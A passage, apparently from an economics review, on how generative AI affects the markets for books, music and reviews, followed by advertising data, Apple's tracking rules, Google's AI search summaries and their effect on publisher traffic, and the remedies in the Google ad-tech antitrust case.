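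Reimers and Waldfogel find in the latest version of *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026) that authors who were already publishing before LLMs arrived have since released more books, and that their output of books without AI text has held steady. This suggests that AI has not displaced these authors as it displaced photographers.

Even so, human authors' income may be falling. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the full text of 14,419 self-published novels through an AI detector and matched them to daily sales on Amazon. Novels with more than a quarter AI text made up 20% of the sample and 12% of sales, but their share of sales had grown to about 20% by the second quarter of 2026.

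The number of novels that sold in a given quarter grew 19-fold over the period, while revenue grew only 9-fold. Those figures exaggerate the fall in revenue per novel, because the sample contains only books published since January 2023 and so starts from almost nothing. Average earnings per book up to 90 days after release are a fairer measure, and they fell in six of eight genres between the 2023 and 2025 releases. Among novels with no AI text, they fell in seven of the eight, so low-earning AI books do not fully explain the decline.

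The exception was fantasy and horror, where AI arrived last and was least common. Revenue per novel without AI text rose there by 35%. This fits the idea that AI books take sales from human ones, but the comparison covers only eight genres, and tastes change for other reasons. The popularity of fantasy romance, for example, could also explain the rise. The fall in revenue per book appears only when 2025 is compared with 2023, because the figure rose in 2024.

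Both studies could be right, because an author can keep publishing while earning less per book, at least for a while. Lower income for authors does not in itself harm readers, who may be spending their money on other books. Readers would be worse off if good writers stopped writing, and neither study covers enough years to rule that out.

Both also depend on AI detectors, and *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) points out that the accuracy of these detectors varies sharply with how the author produced the text. They could classify a chatbot's draft as human-written if a writer has edited it heavily.

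AI lets people publish more than any human could write. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy reports that Bill Johns has put 445 books written by ChatGPT on sale and tries to add ten a week, the most Amazon allows, although some have never sold a copy. By contrast, the highest-earning AI novel in Chakrabarty and colleagues' sample sold 80,431 copies and brought in $643,000.

These results matter in US copyright cases over whether training AI models on books without permission is "fair use". One test is whether the new product harms the market for the original. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge said that a flood of competing works could decide such a case, but that nobody had supplied the evidence. Goldberg and Lam think their results may support paying the people whose work trained the models. Payment would help keep human creators in business, but it would raise the cost of the AI-generated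 work that buyers have gained from.

### Music that few people hear

The streaming service Deezer has received a larger influx of AI-generated content, with much less effect on listeners. It received about 10,000 AI tracks a day in January 2025 and 60,000 a year later, according to Music Business Worldwide's *75,000 AI-generated tracks now flood Deezer daily*. By June 2026 the figure had reached 90,000, and at their peak AI tracks made up more than half of all new uploads, according to the company's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026).

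Yet AI tracks account for only 1–3% of listening on Deezer. In 2025, 85% of streams of these tracks were fraudulent, according to Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026). Fraudsters upload tracks and have software play them to collect royalties. If the 2025 fraud rate still applies, only about two to five of every 1,000 plays on Deezer are real people listening to AI tracks.

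Deezer keeps fully generated tracks out of its recommendations, playlists and charts, so most listeners would have to go looking for them. The low share therefore does not show that people dislike AI music, and a service that recommended it freely could have a very different share. Deezer also planned to let users remove fully generated tracks from search results starting in December, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Deezer to Launch AI Music Filter as Survey Finds User Demand* (2026).

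Listeners often cannot tell whether music is AI-generated. Deezer (2026) and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in eight countries. Among streaming users, 74% thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music, but Deezer's data indicate that 57% of people have some in theirs. About 80% wanted services to label AI music. People may like a song and still feel misled when they learn that AI generated it, much as people in Tang and colleagues' chatbot study objected to hidden ads in replies they had rated highly.

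Fraud takes money directly from musicians when a service divides a fixed pot of royalties according to plays. Deezer doesn't pay for streams it identifies as fraudulent, and in July it said it would delete the tracks involved, along with AI tracks that nobody had played for six months.

### When the platform makes the content

Independent sellers supply the AI work in all these markets. Katsamakas and Sánchez Cartas (2024), in *Generative artificial intelligence, content creation, and platforms*, instead model a platform that offers its own generated content alongside human creators' work and also supplies tools to software developers. In their model, generative AI raises prices and reduces the amount of content and the number of creators, which leaves consumers of content worse off.

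A simple example, separate from their model, shows one way a cheaper technology could raise prices. Suppose buyers value a human illustration at $10 and a generated one at $8. Illustrators charge $6, of which the platform keeps 30%, or $1.80. A generated picture costs the platform nothing to make. Buyers gain $4 from a human picture, so the platform can charge at most $4 for a generated one while the illustrators are there. If they leave, it can charge $8. The platform therefore has a reason to raise its commission or push human work down the search results until the illustrators leave. Buyers then pay $8 for a picture worth $8 to them, and their gain falls from $4 to nothing.

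The example works only if the platform owns the generated pictures and buyers have nowhere else to go. If a rival site still sold the illustrators' work for $6, nobody would pay $8 for a generated picture. Katsamakas and Sánchez Cartas similarly find a weaker effect in competitive markets, and in markets that are expensive to enter. They also find that platforms have some reason to limit their use of AI. In the example, the platform would have such a reason if many buyers came for human work and left when it disappeared.

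The data so far do not match the prediction about prices. In Reimers and Waldfogel's sample, books with AI text cost $7.93 on average and other books cost $16.53, though the two groups contain different kinds of book. The image marketplace gained sellers overall, but the number of people working without AI fell. That number apparently did not fall in books. However, Amazon and the image marketplace mainly host other people's AI work, so neither is a good test of the model. A music service that filled its own playlists with songs it had generated would be a better test.

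Competition between platforms may not protect variety if they all choose the same AI model. *Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026) gives an example with two platforms and two equally large groups of users. At first each platform uses a different model, each group goes to the platform that suits it better, and average satisfaction is 0.85. When a third model appears that is fairly good for everybody, both platforms switch to it and average satisfaction falls to 0.84. The loss is tiny, but the example shows that a new model can leave users with less choice.

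### Reviews written or summarised by AI

When books or songs flood a market, buyers can use honest reviews to find the good ones, but generative AI makes reviews cheap to write too. A restaurant with 20 genuine reviews averaging three stars can raise its average to four by adding 20 fake five-star ones. It once had to pay people to write them, but a chatbot can write all 20, each in a different style, within a minute.

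Even honest reviews may become less useful. Knight and Bart (2023), in *Generative AI and User-Generated Content*, found that using AI to write reviews on Yelp and Amazon was associated with a significant decline in their quality, although earlier laboratory studies had suggested the opposite. Someone who asks a chatbot to turn "nice food, slow service" into a full review makes it longer but no more informative. The study used reviews from the first year of ChatGPT, and newer models write better, but they still can't supply accurate details about a meal that the diner leaves out.

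Many shops and travel sites now also use AI to summarise their reviews. In *Generative AI as a market intermediary*, a commentary for an FTC conference, Holtz (2026) reports that Quan and Shen compared such summaries with the underlying reviews for 905 hotels on TripAdvisor and found the summaries more positive. Holtz calls the result striking but notes that it comes from one website and one way of making summaries, so it doesn't show that AI summaries are always more positive than the reviews.

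The harm would depend on which hotels benefit. If every summary were slightly too positive, travellers would still choose the better hotel but might expect too much of it. If the summaries mostly left out complaints, bad hotels would gain more than good ones, and some travellers would pick the wrong one. Holtz adds that buyers who have a bad experience often lose trust in the whole marketplace, which also hurts its honest sellers.

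Choi and colleagues ran a long randomised experiment with AI-written summaries on a large car-selling website in Asia. Holtz reports that summaries labelled as AI-written increased shoppers' early engagement but led to fewer purchases than identical summaries without the label. The experiment compared many versions at once, which makes chance findings more likely, and Holtz doubts that the pattern holds generally.

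AI can also give buyers useful information. The AI-written product descriptions covered earlier raised sales without raising returns. Fang and colleagues also tested a chatbot that answered shoppers' questions before they bought. It raised sales by about 16%, the largest gain in their experiments. A shopper who wants to know whether a coat is waterproof benefits from an immediate and correct answer, but the sales figures don't measure how often the answers were correct.

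### Rules against fake reviews

In the US, an FTC rule has banned fake reviews since October 2024, including AI-generated ones attributed to customers who don't exist. It covers businesses that write, buy or sell such reviews, and a court can fine a business more than $50,000 for each knowing violation. In December 2025 the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies.

The FTC has been less willing to act against the makers of AI tools. In 2024 it accused Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant, of letting customers generate detailed reviews from almost no information, and Rytr agreed to stop offering the feature. In December 2025, under new leadership, the FTC cancelled that settlement, partly because it thought the order unduly burdened AI innovation. It now pursues whoever posts the fake review. That spares people who use the tool honestly, but thousands of small sellers are much harder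 to find than one software company.

The UK makes websites more responsible for fake reviews. Since April 2025 the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act has banned fake reviews and required sites that publish reviews to take reasonable steps to prevent and remove fake ones. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court. In 2025 the CMA also obtained promises from Google and Amazon, under the previous law, to detect fake reviews better and to penalise businesses that use them.

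The UK act also forbids sites from presenting information derived from reviews in a misleading way. This could cover an AI summary that leaves out the complaints, even if every review behind it is genuine.

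## Do advertising data and generated search answers strengthen large platforms?

Most of the world's advertising money now goes to services that a few large platforms dominate. The research company WARC forecast that advertisers would spend $1.34 trillion worldwide in 2026, 11.9% more than in 2025 (Podnews, *Global advertising spend surges 11.9% to $1.34trn this year despite consumer caution*, 2026). It expected social media, search and retail media (ads sold by shops such as Amazon) to take 66.4% of that spending (Rijo, *WARC forecasts social media ad spend gains 21.3% to $394.6bn in 2026*, 2026). Ad spending on publishing would fall by 2.4%.

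Meta earned $59.4 billion from advertising in the second quarter of 2026. That is an annual rate of about $238 billion, or roughly 18% of WARC's worldwide advertising total and 60% of its social media total. Google handles about 90% of the world's searches. US search advertising brought in $102.9 billion in 2024, nearly 40% of all US internet ad revenue, according to *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026).

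Market power depends on how easily advertisers and users could leave a platform, and data can make leaving harder. A large market share does not prove market power, because a platform can also grow by offering a better service or cheaper ads.

### How data can protect a large platform

In the earlier auction between advertisers A and B, better prediction raised the platform's revenue from $8 to $20 per thousand views. A rival without the data would have to show each user two and a half times as many ads to earn the same amount, which would make its service less pleasant. If it did not show more ads, it would have less money to improve the service. Either choice helps the larger platform attract more users, whose behaviour improves its predictions. Advertisers also move to the larger platform because they get more sales for their money there.

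The benefit of extra data shrinks as a platform grows. Suppose 0.5% of the people who see an ad buy the product. After 10,000 views, the platform has recorded about 50 sales, and its estimate of the sale rate will typically be off by about 14% due to chance. After a million views the typical error is 1.4%, and after 100 million it is 0.14%. A rival with a million views will therefore nearly always pick the same winning ad as a platform with 100 million.

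That calculation covers only the average viewer. If a platform wants separate estimates for 1,000 kinds of viewer, a million views give it only about five sales for each kind, and the typical error rises to 45%. With 100 million views, the error is 4.5%. Prediction models narrow the gap by learning from similar people and products, but a platform's size should still help most with products that few people buy.

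Small search engines have a similar problem with rare queries, because they may have no data on how people respond to the results. KGI (2026), a policy institute at Georgetown University, argued that the UK's proposed rules for Google would do little to make critical data available to rival search engines.

New companies can still enter. ChatGPT built a huge audience without advertising data. But its ad revenue is less than half a percent of Meta's, so it is too early to tell whether a large audience is enough to build an ad business as profitable as Meta's.

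### What are off-site data worth?

Facebook usually needs off-site data to learn which ads lead to sales. The Becker Friedman Institute summarises an experiment in which Wernerfelt and colleagues measured the value of this data across more than 100,000 advertising accounts. They withheld the ads from some randomly chosen users so they could count only the customers the ads had brought in. For a small share of traffic, Meta's system then chose ads using data on who clicked on Facebook, but not on who bought anything elsewhere.

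The median cost of gaining an extra customer was $43.88 with off-site data. Losing the data raised costs by 37%, which would bring the median to about $60. Small advertisers bore most of the increase, as would be expected for sellers of niche products. Over the next six months, ads aimed at likely buyers brought in substantially more long-term customers per dollar than ads aimed at people likely to click.

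These figures give a rough idea of how much market power the data could give Meta. If a rival matched Meta in everything except off-site data, its ads would cost the typical advertiser $60 per customer. Meta could then raise its prices by up to 37% before that advertiser preferred the rival. The real figure may be smaller, because the experiment changed only a small part of the traffic. If every advertiser lost the data, all would bid less, and lower ad prices would offset some of the loss.

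### Apple's limit on tracking

Apple's App Tracking Transparency tested the value of these data on a much larger scale. From April 2021, iPhone apps had to ask permission before they could read the device identifier that Meta had used to match sales to ads. About 80–85% of users refused, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Barred From Stalking Us Across the Internet, Returns for Some Advertisers Plummet*. Most Android phones kept sharing an identifier unless the owner worked through several settings.

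Aridor, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms*, found that click-through rates fell by 37% on Meta ads aimed at likely buyers, which relied most on the lost data. (Wernerfelt and colleagues' 37% measures costs, not clicks, so the match is a coincidence.) The researchers had weekly advertising data from 1,221 online sellers and sales data by device type from 773, according to the University of Hamburg's *Apple's ATT leads to significant revenue losses for SMEs* (2025).

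Sellers moved advertising money from Meta to Google, but this did not make up for the loss. Revenue at the firms that had depended most on Meta fell by 8–40% relative to less exposed firms, depending on the method. Small firms suffered most. They had received about 60% of their traffic from Meta's ads, compared with 30% for large firms. If clicks from Meta fell by 37% and nothing replaced them, a small firm would lose 22% of its traffic and a large one 11%. Orders from new customers fell first, which later reduced the number of repeat customers.

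The revenue figures measure gaps between firms, so they can overstate the loss to the whole market. Suppose two shops each have $100 in sales. Sales at the shop that relies on Meta fall to $80, and the other shop gains half of the lost sales, rising to $110. The first shop is now 27% behind the second, but their combined sales have fallen by only 5%.

Shops were also reopening after pandemic lockdowns in 2021, which could have hurt small online sellers anyway. However, when the researchers compared firms by how much they sold on Apple devices, revenue growth fell about 40% more at firms that depended heavily on Apple devices. A general return to physical shops would not obviously produce that pattern.

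The study gives strong evidence of harm to small sellers but weaker evidence of harm to buyers. The University of Hamburg suggests that shops may raise prices to cover higher advertising costs, but the results it reports cover ads and revenue, not prices. Any price increase would also have to be weighed against the drop in fraud complaints that Bian and co-authors found after Apple's change.

Apple's change also showed that data affect competition between platforms. Meta's share of the online advertising market fell by 4.4%, and Google seems to have gained most of that business. Google could still track people across its search engine, YouTube, Gmail and Maps, while Meta could track them only within its own apps. A limit on sharing data between companies therefore favours a company that owns many services. Meta has since recovered, partly by using statistical estimates and better prediction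 models, which a smaller advertising company would have found much harder to build.

Targeting helps a small new shop compete with famous brands, but the shop then depends on a platform that can raise its prices and on data that another company can cut off. Aridor, Hollenbeck and McCarthy note in *Tracking-Based Advertising After Apple's App Tracking Transparency* that other advertising networks were poor substitutes for Meta even after its ads had become much less effective. Their larger study concludes that Apple's tracking rule has made starting a small online shop substantially more expensive.

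### A privacy rule written by a competitor

Apple sells ads too, so its rule also affected its competitors. Its definition of tracking covers activity across other companies' apps and websites, so Apple could keep using data from its own services, while many app makers depended on data from other companies.

Apple used a gentler prompt for its own personalised ads than the one it required in other companies' apps. Tsai (2026), in *App Tracking Transparency Changes in Germany*, quotes the technology writer Nick Heer's comparison of the two. Other companies' apps had to show "Ask App Not to Track" as the top button, while Apple's own prompt had the option to turn off personalised ads at the bottom.

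France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, fined Apple €150 million in March 2025 for the way it had run the system between April 2021 and July 2023. In *Targeted advertising*, the authority accepted the aim of protecting privacy but found Apple's method neither necessary nor proportionate. It said the rules particularly hurt smaller publishers, which rely on other companies' data to pay for their apps. It also used Aridor and colleagues' findings to reject Apple's argument that advertisers had not suffered.

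Italy followed in December 2025 by fining Apple €98.6 million. Its competition authority found that Apple's consent rules for other developers were stricter than privacy law required and stricter than those Apple applied to itself, according to Portolano Cavallo's *Italian competition authority fines big tech €98.6 million for exploitative abuse*. Ferrari and Hirst (2025) report in *Apple fined €98m in Italy for abusive app-tracking rules* that the authority ordered Apple to stop immediately and said the consent prompts had raised rivals' advertising costs. Apple said it would appeal and defended its "strong privacy protections", according to TechCentral.ie's *Italy fines Apple nearly €100m over app privacy feature* (2025).

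Germany's competition authority also found that Apple's own apps had more favourable consent prompts, according to Reuters' *Apple to change app data consent rules, German regulator says*. It chose to make Apple's commitments binding. The decision, announced on 17 August 2026, requires Apple to remove the word "tracking" and a warning hand symbol from the prompt. App makers will get up to 4,000 characters to explain why they want the data, and ways to avoid asking the same person for consent twice (PPC Land, 2026). Apple has four months to make the changes and must keep to them for seven years. It still maintains that its original rules complied with competition law, according to Rechsteiner's *Apple ändert App-Tracking-Abfrage nach Druck des deutschen Bundeskartellamts* (2026).

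The German settlement drew criticism from both sides. The advertising association ZAW, which had helped bring the complaint, argued in *Apple must amend ATTF rules* (2026) that the commitments fell short of what the authority had found. Reuter (2026), in *Kartellamt verpflichtet Apple zu manipulativem Design*, objected that the settlement weakened a warning that had protected users well. Longer explanations from companies that want the data could indeed confuse people. Apple could have kept its short warning and shown an equally blunt one for its own ads, which would have treated competitors more fairly without weakening the protection. Even with identical prompts, Apple, Google and Meta would still have an advantage because they have so much data of their own.

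The new prompt could provide another natural experiment. If more German users agree to share their data, researchers can check whether small shops that sell mainly in Germany gain sales and whether fraud complaints rise. They would need to compare Germany with a country that keeps the old prompt, but reports differ on which countries those are. iClarified (2026) says the changes apply only to devices and App Store accounts in Germany, while The Next Web's *Apple bows to Germany and rewrites its tracking-consent rules* says they cover almost all of the EU.

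### Do search summaries take clicks from publishers?

Google's search engine depends on other companies' websites, but its AI Overviews give people less reason to visit them. These summaries, which Google made a standard part of US search in May 2024, appear at the top of the results page and use publishers' articles to answer the query. A publisher that loses a visit also loses the chance to show an ad, win a subscriber or learn what the reader likes.

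The Pew Research Center studied a month of browsing by 900 US adults in 2025. According to MediaPost, people clicked on an ordinary result in about 8% of searches with an AI-generated summary and 15% of searches without one. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports that they clicked on a source cited in the summary in about 1% of cases. But summaries may appear more often for simple questions, where people would not have clicked on a result anyway, so this comparison cannot show how many clicks summaries prevent.

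Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, avoided this problem with a randomised experiment. In January and February 2026, US Chrome users installed a browser extension on their computers for two weeks. For 374 people, the extension removed every AI summary and moved the other results up. Another 396 people saw Google as usual. Over 95% of each group either noticed no change or were unsure.

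The latest version of the study covers 68,089 searches, about 41% of which triggered a summary, according to PPC Land. In those searches, people made an average of 0.62 clicks per search on outside websites when the extension hid the summary and 0.37 when they could see it, a fall of 39.8%. The share of searches with no outside click rose from 54% to 73%. Clicks did not differ between the groups when a search triggered no summary, which supports the conclusion that the summaries caused the fall. Only summaries at the very top of the page had an effect, but 87% of summaries appeared there.

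The loss is smaller when averaged over all searches. People who used Google as usual made 0.53 clicks to outside sites per search, and without summaries they would have made about 0.10 more. The summaries therefore cut these clicks by roughly 16%. If Google showed summaries on more searches, the total loss would grow even if the effect of each summary stayed the same.

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan found a broadly similar effect on Wikipedia during 2024. They compared search visits to about 500,000 English articles with visits to the German and French versions, whose readers live mostly in places where AI summaries were not yet standard. English visits fell by 5.45% relative to German ones and 4.82% relative to French ones, or about 100 million visits a month. These figures replace an earlier estimate of about 15%, which *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites. Only about 40% of English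 Wikipedia's traffic comes from the US. If the whole fall took place there, US visits dropped by 12–14%, close to the 16% in the experiment. But the method cannot rule out other causes, such as faster growth in ChatGPT use among English speakers.

Publishers often report much larger losses, but not all of these losses are due to summaries. Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*, but two of those three years came before AI Overviews were standard. Some sites may gain from the summaries. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite research that found more comments and commenters on Reddit, which the summaries often cite.

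### Google's objections

Google disputes that its summaries have caused a large overall loss. Google's head of search, Reid (2025), said in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* that total clicks to websites were "relatively stable" from one year to the next. She attributed this to people searching more and seeing more links. She criticised outside studies for flawed methods and for counting losses that began before the AI features. Google also said that Pew's set of searches was not representative.

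Total clicks could stay stable even if Agarwal and Sen's result is correct. If summaries cut clicks per search by 16%, searches would have to grow by about 19% to make up for it. The experiment found no difference in how often people searched, but it lasted only two weeks, which may be too short for habits to change. Reid gave no figures that outsiders could check. Google could largely settle the matter by publishing clicks and searches by month, country and type of website.

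Google also argues that the lost clicks are worth little. Reid said in 2026 that AI mostly removes "bounce" clicks, in which someone opens a page, finds a quick fact and leaves (Search Engine Land, *Google's Liz Reid on AI search changes, query shifts, and AI slop*). Agarwal and Sen tested this by comparing how long people stayed on the websites they visited, how often they left within ten seconds and how often they returned to the search results. None of these measures differed meaningfully between the groups, so the clicks that summaries prevented seem to have been about as valuable as the rest.

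Participants were equally satisfied with their searches whether or not they saw summaries. That casts doubt on how much the summaries help readers, although a survey at the end of two weeks could easily miss a few seconds saved on each search. Clicks on sponsored links did not change detectably, so Google seems to have kept its ad income from these searches while publishers lost visits. Its ad exchange may still lose some business, because publishers with fewer visits show fewer ads.

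### Why can't publishers refuse?

A publisher could stop Google from using its articles, but the usual ways of doing so also reduce its readership. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found in its *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) that Google provided 37% of online referrals to a group of news publishers, more than all other outside sources combined. Google's main crawler, the software that collects web pages, gathers articles for both ordinary results and AI features, so a publisher that blocks the crawler blocks it for both.

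Publishers have had three main controls over how Google uses their pages. One removes a page from Google Search. Another keeps the page out of AI Overviews but also removes the short description under its link. Google's earlier research found that showing less detail cut traffic by 45%. The third, Google-Extended, covers uses such as training future Gemini models but does not keep articles out of AI Overviews. In June 2026 the CMA ordered Google to let publishers opt out without being penalised in search rankings.

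Even a free opt-out may do little for a publisher acting alone. Suppose ten news sites cover the same story, and each gets 10 clicks from Google without a summary and 6 with one. If one site opts out, Google can still write the summary from the other nine. The site that opted out still gets at most 6 clicks, and perhaps fewer, because it loses any that came from the summary's citations. If all ten opted out, Google would have nothing to summarise and each site would get its 10 clicks back, but no site has a reason to go first. A newspaper with exclusive reporting is in a stronger position, since Google cannot find the same facts elsewhere.

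Licence fees for content could replace some of the lost ad income. But Agarwal and Sen warn that large publishers can negotiate licensing deals more easily than small ones, and that the fees do not bring a publisher new subscribers or data about its readers. Publishers that rely on these fees would depend on Google for income as well as traffic.

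## What have courts and competition authorities done about advertising and search?

Many publishers depend on Google both to sell their ad space and to send them readers. In April 2025 Leonie Brinkema, a US federal judge in Virginia, ruled that Google had illegally monopolised two parts of this advertising business. In September 2026 she refused to make the company sell either part. Other US judges have ordered changes to Google's search business and rejected a case against Meta. The European Commission has fined Google and may still demand a sale. The rulings against Google rest mainly on harm to advertisers, publishers and rivals, from which the authorities inferred harm to consumers.

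### How does Google sell ads on other companies' sites?

When someone opens a news article, software called an ad server decides which ad fills each space. It collects bids from ad exchanges, where advertisers bid through buying tools. Google owns a leading product at each stage: the ad server DFP (which had about 90% of its market), the exchange AdX, and the buying tool AdWords (now Google Ads).

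Suppose an advertiser bids $10 per thousand views on AdX, which keeps 20%, leaving the publisher $8. Another bids $9.50 on a rival exchange that keeps 10%, leaving the publisher $8.55. If the publisher can freely choose the second bid, AdX has to cut its fee or lose business. Brinkema found that Google had used its control of the chain to escape this pressure.

Google did this partly by tying AdX to DFP. Publishers wanted AdX because it brought bids from the many businesses that use AdWords, but they could get its real-time bids only if they also used DFP. Leaving DFP would have cost them much of their income, so rival ad servers struggled to win customers. Google could then set rules inside DFP that helped AdX. Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, names three of them:

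- "First Look" let AdX buy a space before other exchanges could make a live bid. DFP compared AdX's offer with an estimate based on past prices. If that estimate was $6, AdX could win with $6.50, even if a rival would have paid $9 to reach this particular reader.
- "Last Look" showed AdX the best competing price before it made its own offer, so it could win by bidding slightly more.
- "Unified Pricing Rules" stopped publishers from setting a higher minimum price for AdX than for other exchanges, which some had done to reduce their dependence on Google.

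Brinkema found that these practices had reduced rivals' scale and harmed customers (quoted in Koran, 2025, *Untangling Google's Anticompetitive Tying*). With less scale, rivals put less pressure on AdX's fee, which stayed at about 20% for more than a decade.

The government won only part of its case. Constantin (2026) points out in *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* that Brinkema did not find Google's tools for advertisers unlawful. This made it harder to argue for remedies on the advertisers' side.

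### Why did the judge refuse a sale?

The US Department of Justice and 17 states asked for three structural changes. Google would have had to sell AdX within a year of the final judgment, publish the code that DFP uses to pick the winning ad, and sell the rest of DFP if competition still did not recover (Rijo, 2026, *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies*).

In a brief filed before the remedies trial, the Department of Justice (2025) said the root of the problem was Google's common control of DFP, AdX and AdWords. A company that owns all three earns more when AdX wins an auction, so it has a lasting incentive to favour AdX. If a court bans one method, the company can look for another. Google had already replaced Last Look with the Unified Pricing Rules.

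Brinkema rejected all three proposals in a two-page order on 2 September 2026. In the full opinion, unsealed two weeks later, she called a sale "neither realistic nor needed", according to TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*. She thought separating AdX would be too complex and that rules on Google's conduct could achieve the same result. She also agreed with Google that courts do not use divestiture to remedy unlawful tying.

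The judge criticised the government for seeking a sale without having found a buyer. Montoya replies that interested companies had testified but could not commit before examining the business. This is fair, because a buyer could hardly agree a price without knowing exactly what Google would have to sell and on what terms.

The government weakened its case for a sale at trial when its lead economist, questioned by the judge, accepted that a sale would be unnecessary if conduct rules were well designed and enforced. Google noted this in its closing brief. The disagreement was therefore largely about whether anyone could enforce such rules against Google.

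The likely delay was another argument against a sale. Digiday's *Pragmatism, not idealism, will determine the fate of Google's ad tech empire* estimated that an appeal could take 18 to 30 months and push any sale well into 2028. Conduct rules can take effect during an appeal. Brinkema worried that AI could disrupt the industry before a long break-up was finished, although she accepted that it had changed advertising technology less than search.

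Her argument about AI is reasonable as a warning about delay but is a weak reason to expect more competition. AI search summaries could shrink the whole market by cutting visits to publishers' sites, without giving publishers a better alternative to AdX. Google also makes the best-known of these summaries, so it could gain from the disruption.

### What must Google change?

The remedies aim to let publishers use one Google product without the others. AdX must send live bids to rival ad servers, according to the Department of Justice (2026). Google must also connect AdX and DFP to Prebid, open-source software that lets a publisher collect bids from many exchanges at once. DFP must work with other exchanges the same way it works with AdX, and Google must give publishers more data about its auctions.

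AdWords is no longer allowed to favour AdX when it bids, although advertisers can still set target returns on their spending, which affect where their money goes. The ban may be the most important change for fees. If AdWords bids $10 through both AdX, which charges a 20% fee, and a rival that charges 10%, the publisher gets $8 from AdX and $9 from the rival. AdX would have to cut its fee to compete, much as it would if another company owned it.

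The result depends on AdWords bidding the same amount through both exchanges. If it bid only $8.80 through the rival, the publisher would get $7.92 and would choose AdX. A bid 12% lower is therefore enough to cancel the rival's lower fee. AdWords constantly adjusts its bids for legitimate reasons, such as how likely a reader is to buy, so an outsider who saw the lower bid could not easily tell why Google had made it.

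Government lawyers warned that Google could manipulate its algorithms in ways "too difficult to detect", according to ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026). A monitor and a technical committee will oversee compliance. They could test for favouritism by randomly assigning similar ad spaces to AdX or a rival exchange and comparing the bids from AdWords. Google estimates that its exchange technology handles 55 million requests per second, so even a 1% difference should show up quickly, provided Google gives them the data.

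The rules will last six years, as Google proposed, instead of the fifteen the government wanted. Montoya adds that Brinkema rejected nearly all the proposed protections against retaliation. Brinkema also left out DV360, the buying tool Google offers to large advertisers. A publisher that complains about AdX may still rely on it for much of its income, so weak protection against retaliation could discourage the publishers best placed to notice a violation.

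### Would a sale have worked better?

The best argument for making Google sell AdX is that a sale would change Google's incentives. Google would have no reason to steer bids towards an exchange it no longer owned, and an independent AdX would have no reason to help DFP. The government's trial slides, published by the Department of Justice, also cite a 1961 Supreme Court decision, which reasoned that policing an injunction could involve judges more deeply in business than a simple sale would.

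Critics also think the ruling makes breaking the law look profitable. Google keeps every part of the business, and Brinkema's order lasts for less time than AdX held its fee at 20%. Jason Kint, who heads the publishers' trade body Digital Content Next, told The New York Times that Google was very good at turning constraints to its advantage. He also rejected the idea that display ads no longer matter because their share of Google's revenue is falling, according to PPC Land's *Digital Content Next says Google must now deliver ad tech fixes* (2026).

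Defenders can point out that selling AdX would not have removed the need for conduct rules. Google would still have owned AdWords, and AdX's new owner would have wanted access to AdWords advertisers, so the court would have had to decide how AdWords should treat AdX and every other exchange. A faulty separation could also have interrupted the income of publishers, whom the remedy was supposed to help.

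Some evidence suggests that publishers can reach AdWords' advertisers without AdX. At trial, Brinkema asked a Google witness what would happen if AdX disappeared. The witness said Google would naturally respond by connecting its advertiser tools to Prebid. If that connection works well, publishers may not need AdX, whoever owns it.

The conduct rules seem likely to lower fees if the monitors get good data and act quickly. Otherwise, Google will still have the motive and the means to favour AdX, and the government's case for a sale will look stronger. AdX's fee and the share of AdWords spending that goes through rival exchanges should be a better guide to whether the rules are working than the number of new technical connections.

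The order gave both sides until early October to file a joint proposal for the final judgment, with separate versions of any terms they disputed. After the opinion became public, the Department of Justice called it a significant victory but said it was still considering its options. That left room for an appeal against the court's refusal to order a sale, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*. Google has said it intends to challenge the finding that it broke the law. Either side normally has 60 days to appeal after the court enters final judgment.

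### Could Europe still force a sale?

The European Commission took a similar view of Google's conduct but differed on the remedy. In September 2025 it fined Google €2.95 billion for favouring its own services. It found that Google's publisher ad server, DFP, gave Google's ad exchange, AdX, an unfair advantage in bidding, and that Google Ads steered most of its demand towards AdX, according to Digiday's *Google, the 'Teflon monopolist,' braces for even more challenges*.

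The Commission gave Google 60 days to propose a way to end its conflicts of interest. The Commission's preliminary view was that Google could end them only by selling part of its services. In November 2025, Google offered to change its products but did not offer a sale. Constantin reported in September 2026, a year after the fine, that the Commission's view on a sale was still preliminary, so it had not yet ordered one.

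The fine alone probably does little to change Google's incentives, because a single payment does not affect how much Google earns the next time AdX wins an auction. The fine equals a little over a tenth of the roughly $30 billion in revenue that Google's ad-tech business produced in 2025, though Google passes much of that revenue on to publishers.

The US ruling does not bind the Commission, but if the American rules bring AdX's fee down, Google can propose the same rules in Europe as a less disruptive remedy than a sale. If they fail, the Commission will have evidence that a sale is necessary. European publishers would go on paying the fee while the Commission waited for that evidence.

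### Do ad fees reach shoppers?

Tech Policy Press' *The Google Ad Tech Remedies Matter to You Too* argues that Google's conduct made advertisers pay more and led publishers to build higher paywalls. Both effects are plausible, but advertisers and publishers cannot both bear all of the same fee. Any part that advertisers bear could raise product prices, while any part that publishers bear is more likely to reduce the quality of free websites.

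Suppose the two highest bids for a thousand views are $10 and $9, and the winner pays $9. After a 20% fee, the publisher receives $7.20. If the fee falls to 10%, the publisher receives $8.10, but the advertiser still pays $9. The publisher gets the whole saving, so the advertiser has no reason to cut its prices. Over time, the extra income might lead publishers to produce more pages with more ad space, which could lower the cost of ads. Shoppers would then get some of the benefit.

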